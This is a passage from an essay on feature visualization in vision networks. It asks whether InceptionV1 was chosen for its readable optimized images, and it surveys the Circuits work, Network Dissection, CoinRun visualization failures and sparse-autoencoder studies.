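$$S(I,I) - S(R,I) = \big[S(R,R) - S(R,I)\big] + \big[S(I,I) - S(R,R)\big]$$

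The first bracket is the improvement ResNet-50 gets from using its own settings. The second is the gap that remains between the networks when each has its best settings. If tuning accounts for the whole difference between the networks, the second bracket should be close to zero.

A suitable experiment could go as follows:

1. Pick units at random from similar relative depths in both networks. Use the original InceptionV1 weights, and say which version of ResNet-50 is involved. Set half of the units aside for the final test.
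2. Define one range of settings for both networks. It should cover the step size, the number of steps, the steepness of the frequency rescaling, and the size of the shifts, rotations, crops and noise.
3. Try the same number of random combinations, perhaps a few hundred, on each network.
4. Choose the best combination for each network by a rule fixed in advance.
5. Run both combinations on both networks, using the units set aside.
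6. Repeat the search with priors of different strengths, from none at all to MACO's fixed magnitudes.

The rule should favor images that help people predict which photographs activate a unit, with dataset examples as a control. If it favored low noise instead, the search would tend to select blurry images. Having people judge hundreds of combinations would be expensive, so the program that Zimmermann and colleagues built to stand in for participants could do the search, and people could judge only the final test. Someone would first need to confirm that the program is reliable for optimized images.

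The nine-network study by Zimmermann and colleagues came closest to this. InceptionV1's settings carried over poorly, which suggests that the first bracket is not zero. Few differences between networks were significant after tuning, so the second bracket may be small for the convolutional networks. But the researchers tuned only some of the settings and didn't run each network's settings on the others, so their results don't show how large either bracket is.

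## How the difference shaped which networks were studied

Much of what researchers know about individual neurons in vision networks comes from InceptionV1. If they chose it because its optimized images are easy to read, their findings may not apply to networks with noisier images, which could work differently.

### The selection argument

To state the argument exactly, let $F$ be a property of a trained network, such as the share of its neurons that respond to something people can name. Let $S$ be 1 for the networks that researchers study and 0 for the others. The average of $F$ among the studied networks then differs from the average over all networks by

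$$\mathbb{E}[F \mid S=1] - \mathbb{E}[F] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F, S)}{P(S=1)}$$

Suppose people can name what 60% of the neurons respond to in three networks and 30% in seven others. The average across all ten networks is 39%. Someone who studied only the first three would report 60%, which is 21 percentage points too high.

The error disappears if $F$ has nothing to do with the choice of network. If researchers picked InceptionV1 only because colleagues had built it, one network would still be a tiny sample, but there would be no reason to expect it to be easier to understand than most. If they picked it because its images were readable, we should expect it to be easier to understand. They might have done this without intending to, by trying several networks and continuing to work on whichever gave good pictures.

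The argument doesn't affect claims about InceptionV1 itself, because whether one of its layers contains a curve detector doesn't depend on why researchers studied the network. Selecting networks is also separate from selecting units within a network or images for publication. Someone could choose a network at random and still mislead readers by showing only its ten clearest units.

### The projects that used InceptionV1

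*Inceptionism* (2015), a post on Google's research blog by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, presented the images that became known as DeepDream. Its title refers to the Inception networks, which Google researchers had designed. A later Google Research blog post, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, describes the 2017 Distill article as applying the same techniques to individual neurons.

Lucid then made it easy to try other networks, and the notebook that introduces its model collection uses InceptionV4 as the example. But the group's next two Distill articles used InceptionV1 again.

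*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) combined feature visualization with attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network contributed to an output. The paper's interface shows each neuron as its optimized image, so a user can see, for example, that a "floppy ear" neuron helped the network recognize a Labrador.

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues then extended this from single photographs to a whole dataset in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). They made each atlas as follows:

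1. Run a million photographs through InceptionV1 and record one layer's activations at a random position in each.
2. Arrange the million sets of activations on a plane so that similar ones are close together.
3. Divide the plane into a grid and average the activations in each cell.
4. Optimize an image to match each average.

Carter and colleagues used the atlases to find ways to fool the network. One picture seemed to combine a shark's teeth with the red stitching on a baseball, and adding a baseball to a photograph of a gray whale made InceptionV1 classify it as a great white shark. They tested ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each and changed the prediction to the intended class about two times in five. They note that they tested only one network and that atlases from different networks aren't comparable.

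In the Circuits thread, a series of Distill articles from 2020 and 2021, researchers tried to work out what each neuron in InceptionV1 detects and how the weights combine these detectors. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced the project. For a later article, *Curve Circuits* (2021), the group tested its understanding by building curve detectors with weights set by hand. These responded to curves of different sizes and orientations much as InceptionV1's own detectors do.

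In April 2020, OpenAI released Microscope, a website with optimized images and dataset examples for the neurons of eight vision networks (InfoQ, 2020). (OpenAI's announcement also gives the number as nine.) OpenAI compared these networks to the few species that biologists study in depth, and chose ones that interpretability researchers already used often. Visualizing a network systematically can take hundreds of GPU hours, so the website made these networks easier to study than others, which probably encouraged people to keep using them.

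### Why researchers chose InceptionV1

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives the clearest explanation for the choice of network. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues write that they used InceptionV1 because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful," and that they were investigating why.

This reason is about what the neurons detect, which is hard to separate from how good their images look. The interface depends on people being able to read each neuron's image, so a neuron with an unreadable image would be of little use in it, even if the neuron detected something simple.

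Clean gradients don't seem to have been the reason researchers studied InceptionV1. The same article reports that the network's max pooling adds noise and checkerboard patterns to its gradients. To keep these out of their attribution maps, the researchers passed the gradient back through max pooling by dividing it among the inputs in proportion to their activations, and they also canceled the checkerboard patterns. So they worked around bad gradients in a network they already wanted to study.

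A method called Network Dissection gives a way to compare how meaningful neurons are without optimized images. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) applied it to AlexNet, VGG, InceptionV1, ResNet and DenseNet. The method uses photographs in which people have marked the regions that show particular objects, textures and other concepts. If $M_k(x)$ is the region of photograph $x$ where unit $k$ is highly active and $L_c(x)$ is the region labeled with concept $c$, their overlap is

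$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if this overlap is large enough. MIT CSAIL, where the researchers worked, summarizes the ranking as ResNet first, then VGG, InceptionV1 and AlexNet. Judging by the noise in optimized images, one would expect nearly the opposite order.

The ranking shows that InceptionV1's neurons aren't more meaningful by every measure, but it doesn't refute the claim about InceptionV1, because Network Dissection can find only concepts that someone has labeled. For example, it matches unit 372 in layer 3b of InceptionV1 most closely with cats, but the unit appears to detect whiskers pointing left. The ranking also depends on how many different concepts a layer's units match, which favors layers with more channels. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 have up to 2,048 channels,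 while InceptionV1's last module has 1,024. But VGG's last convolutional layers have only 512, and VGG still ranked above InceptionV1.

There are several other possible reasons for the choice:

- **Google origin.** Google researchers designed InceptionV1, and Olah spent four years at Google Brain, according to 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, an interview from 2021. This helps explain the early work. It doesn't explain why the group kept using InceptionV1 after Google had released newer Inception networks, or why Olah's team at OpenAI did.
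- **Ready tools.** Lucid supported many networks, so it didn't force anyone to use InceptionV1. But the code released with *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* included ready-made images of neurons only for InceptionV1, because they took hours to make.
- **Size.** InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons if each channel counts once, and the Circuits collaborators thought a group could work through that many. ResNet-50's convolutions have about 26,600 channels. However, VGG-16's have only 4,224, so size alone would favor VGG-16, at least for someone willing to leave out its large final layers.
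- **Accumulated work.** In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, slides for the 2020 CVPR conference, Olah wrote that the work was mostly on InceptionV1. He proposed trying to understand one network completely and called InceptionV1 the obvious target "given our investment."

Accumulated work probably explains best why the choice lasted. Each study of InceptionV1 made the next one easier, whatever the reason for the first.

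VGG counts against the idea that readable images determined which networks were studied. Olah reportedly said that VGG can be visualized without an image prior, and VGG ranked above InceptionV1 in Network Dissection, yet his group didn't make it their main subject. No one involved seems to have written that they rejected ResNets because the images were noisy. Members of the group later studied RN50x4, a ResNet-based version of CLIP, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*.

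Networks that produced readable images tended to get more attention from researchers, and there is one explicit preference for meaningful neurons, but this evidence doesn't show that researchers chose those networks because of image quality.

### Selection of units and images

By 2020, Olah and his colleagues understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. They understood about 80% of the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers, which the Circuits thread calls early vision. That would be about 850 neurons, so the other 2,150 or so were among the roughly 9,000 neurons in later layers. By this rough calculation, they understood only about a quarter of the neurons in those later layers, which contain most of the famous animal and object detectors.

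Researchers may not have studied some of the remaining neurons enough. Others are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. For example, unit 55 in layer 4e responds to cats and cars. Olah and colleagues describe polysemantic neurons as a major challenge for tracing circuits. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

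A related worry is that people notice only the features they expect. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in the Circuits thread, offers some evidence against this. It describes 15 neurons in layer 3a that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse or blurry patterns on the other. The researchers hadn't expected such neurons, but found them by going through the early layers systematically. They seem to help the network find the edges of objects against out-of-focus backgrounds. The example doesn't show how many unexpected features people miss, however.

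Selective use of images is easiest to check on InceptionV1. Readers can compare published images with those in the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, and they can use Microscope to look up a neuron that someone has written about. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked some examples for their article on atlases, but they also let readers explore the full atlases. A claim about a ResNet that rested on three bad pictures would be harder to check.

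### Features that recur in other networks

The bias from selecting networks matters less if other networks learn the same features. *Zoom In* calls this idea universality and presents it as speculative. Olah and colleagues report finding curve detectors in every non-trivial vision network they had examined carefully. Their examples of recurring features include these and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG and a ResNet.

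Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that InceptionV1 has curve detectors, and only one uses feature visualization, so the evidence doesn't depend on readable optimized images. They also examined dataset examples, tested the neurons on drawn curves, and rotated photographs to see whether one neuron stopped responding as the next began. The other arguments come from the weights: how the network builds the detectors, how later layers use them, and whether a copy with handwritten weights behaves similarly. In principle, someone could run all of these tests on a ResNet.

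Most of the features that recur across networks are in early layers, where visualization tends to work on ResNets too. Kobayashi and Shouno, for instance, got sensible optimized images from the lower layers of their ResNet. So choosing networks by their images would least affect the early layers, which provide the strongest evidence for universality.

Cadena and colleagues compared texture detectors in VGG-19 and ResNet-50 and found that even early layers don't all match. Two networks can therefore share curve detectors but differ in what else they detect.

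In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah went further and said the same circuits form in networks with different architectures and training data. He also said CLIP's early layers resemble those of other networks, while its late layers contain neurons much more abstract than any he had seen before. One responds to the color yellow, the written word "yellow," and the names of yellow objects such as lemons. This shows that conclusions about late layers in one network can fail in another, but not how architecture affects late features, because CLIP and InceptionV1 also differ in training.

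The finding that vision networks learn curve detectors is fairly safe, but estimates of how many neurons are understandable, how many are polysemantic or how well hand-designed patches work could be quite different for a ResNet, because they come largely or entirely from InceptionV1. The Circuits thread found that curve detectors in InceptionV1's layer 3b are concentrated in the branch with 5×5 convolutions. An ordinary ResNet has no such branches, so it can't have the same specialization.

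### A network that optimization could not visualize

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studies a network for which feature visualization failed almost completely. The network plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character must avoid enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. Its input is a 64×64 image of each frame.

The researchers changed the architecture to make it easier to interpret. They removed the original design's residual connections and cut the number of convolutional layers from 12 to 5. They also made the pooling windows the same size as the stride so that they wouldn't overlap, and replaced max pooling with L2 pooling. These changes removed several suspected causes of noisy images.

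Optimization still produced what they call "featureless clouds of color" in every layer except the first. They tried larger and smaller random shifts, a penalty on extreme colors, and other objectives. They also retrained the network with randomly generated characters and objects or with added noise, and briefly tried adversarial training. None of this noticeably improved the images. So removing residual connections and overlapping windows isn't enough to make a network's visualizations readable.

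Dataset examples worked much better. Hilton and colleagues ran a few thousand frames through the network, grouped channels that were active together, and looked at the parts of the frames that activated each group most. In one layer, they found groups that responded to coins, buzzsaws, boxes and the ends of platforms.

They then checked two of these features by editing the weights. After they removed the buzzsaw feature, the network failed 12.76% of levels because of buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, while failures from other causes barely changed. After they removed the feature for enemies moving left, it failed 4.69% of levels because of those enemies, up from 0.16%. The network therefore used both features to play even though optimization couldn't show them, and someone who chose networks by their optimized images would have rejected it.

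Hilton and colleagues suspect that the game is too visually simple. A network can learn to recognize objects from small arrangements of pixels, which works within the game, but the network then responds unpredictably to the unfamiliar images an optimizer produces. Their more general diversity hypothesis is that features become interpretable only if the training data are varied enough. To test it, they trained networks on different numbers of levels, and two researchers judged whether each network's features made sense. The table averages the results over two networks and both judges.

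| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Hilton and colleagues treat the results as illustrative because the judges could partly guess how many levels a network had been trained on, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. The hypothesis also can't explain the gap between InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 by itself, because both networks were trained on ImageNet. It does suggest that training data can matter as much as architecture in making a network hard to visualize.

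### Sparse autoencoders

The newer work on vision networks often studies combinations of neurons instead of single ones. One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these features. It approximates a layer's activations $x$ at one position in an image as

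$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the combination of neurons that represents feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature. Training penalizes the total strength, so only a few features are active at once.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied this method to the network's first five layers. The autoencoder found curve detectors for several orientations that the known ones missed. One neuron in the network responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into a curve detector for each orientation and a third feature that still responded to both. The third feature weakened as Gorton increased the penalty, which suggests it was partly an error of the method.

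Gorton chose InceptionV1 to return to the Circuits project with better tools, and chose curve detectors because earlier researchers had studied them thoroughly. She also corrected an error in Lucent's copy of InceptionV1 so that her network would match the original. Her choices are direct evidence that accumulated work can keep a network in use. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this research.

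Sparse autoencoders also weaken the original reason for preferring InceptionV1. They look for meaningful combinations of neurons, so a network no longer needs unusually meaningful single neurons to be worth studying. Researchers have since applied them to many other networks. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) notes that most of the autoencoders for CLIP work on the residual stream of its image encoder, the running total that its residual connections carry from block to block. It also describes CLIP as arguably the default image encoder for language models that accept images, which is a reason to study CLIP regardless of how its optimized images look.

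Other recent work covers a wider range of encoders. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares CLIP with DINOv2 and I-JEPA, which learn from images without captions. An average image activated about 5 features in CLIP, 8 in I-JEPA and 9 in DINOv2. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) cites both the 2017 Distill article and *Zoom In*, but studies vision transformers instead of InceptionV1.

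If these studies identify features from dataset examples, the quality of optimized images should matter less to the choice of network, because finding dataset examples for an autoencoder's features doesn't require a gradient to reach the pixels. Gorton used both dataset examples and feature visualization. The evidence for the work on transformers is less direct, and nobody seems to have counted how many studies use each method. But Zimmermann and colleagues got no coherent images from vision transformers with the standard method, and researchers went on to study transformers anyway. Newer visualization methods may have helped, but researchers clearly didn't need readable images from the standard method.

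Dataset examples still can't separate what activates a feature from what merely appears alongside it. Attribution is another way to look for causes. It traces an activation back to the parts of a real photograph that produced it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) builds on such methods. The strongest dataset examples can also make a feature look simpler than it is, so Gorton sampled photographs from ten levels of activation.

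Choosing which units to show also remains a problem, because an autoencoder can produce several times as many features as a layer has neurons. Gorton presents her features as examples and says she believes they are representative, but doesn't try to show this systematically. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examines more broadly how interpretable the features from vision autoencoders are.
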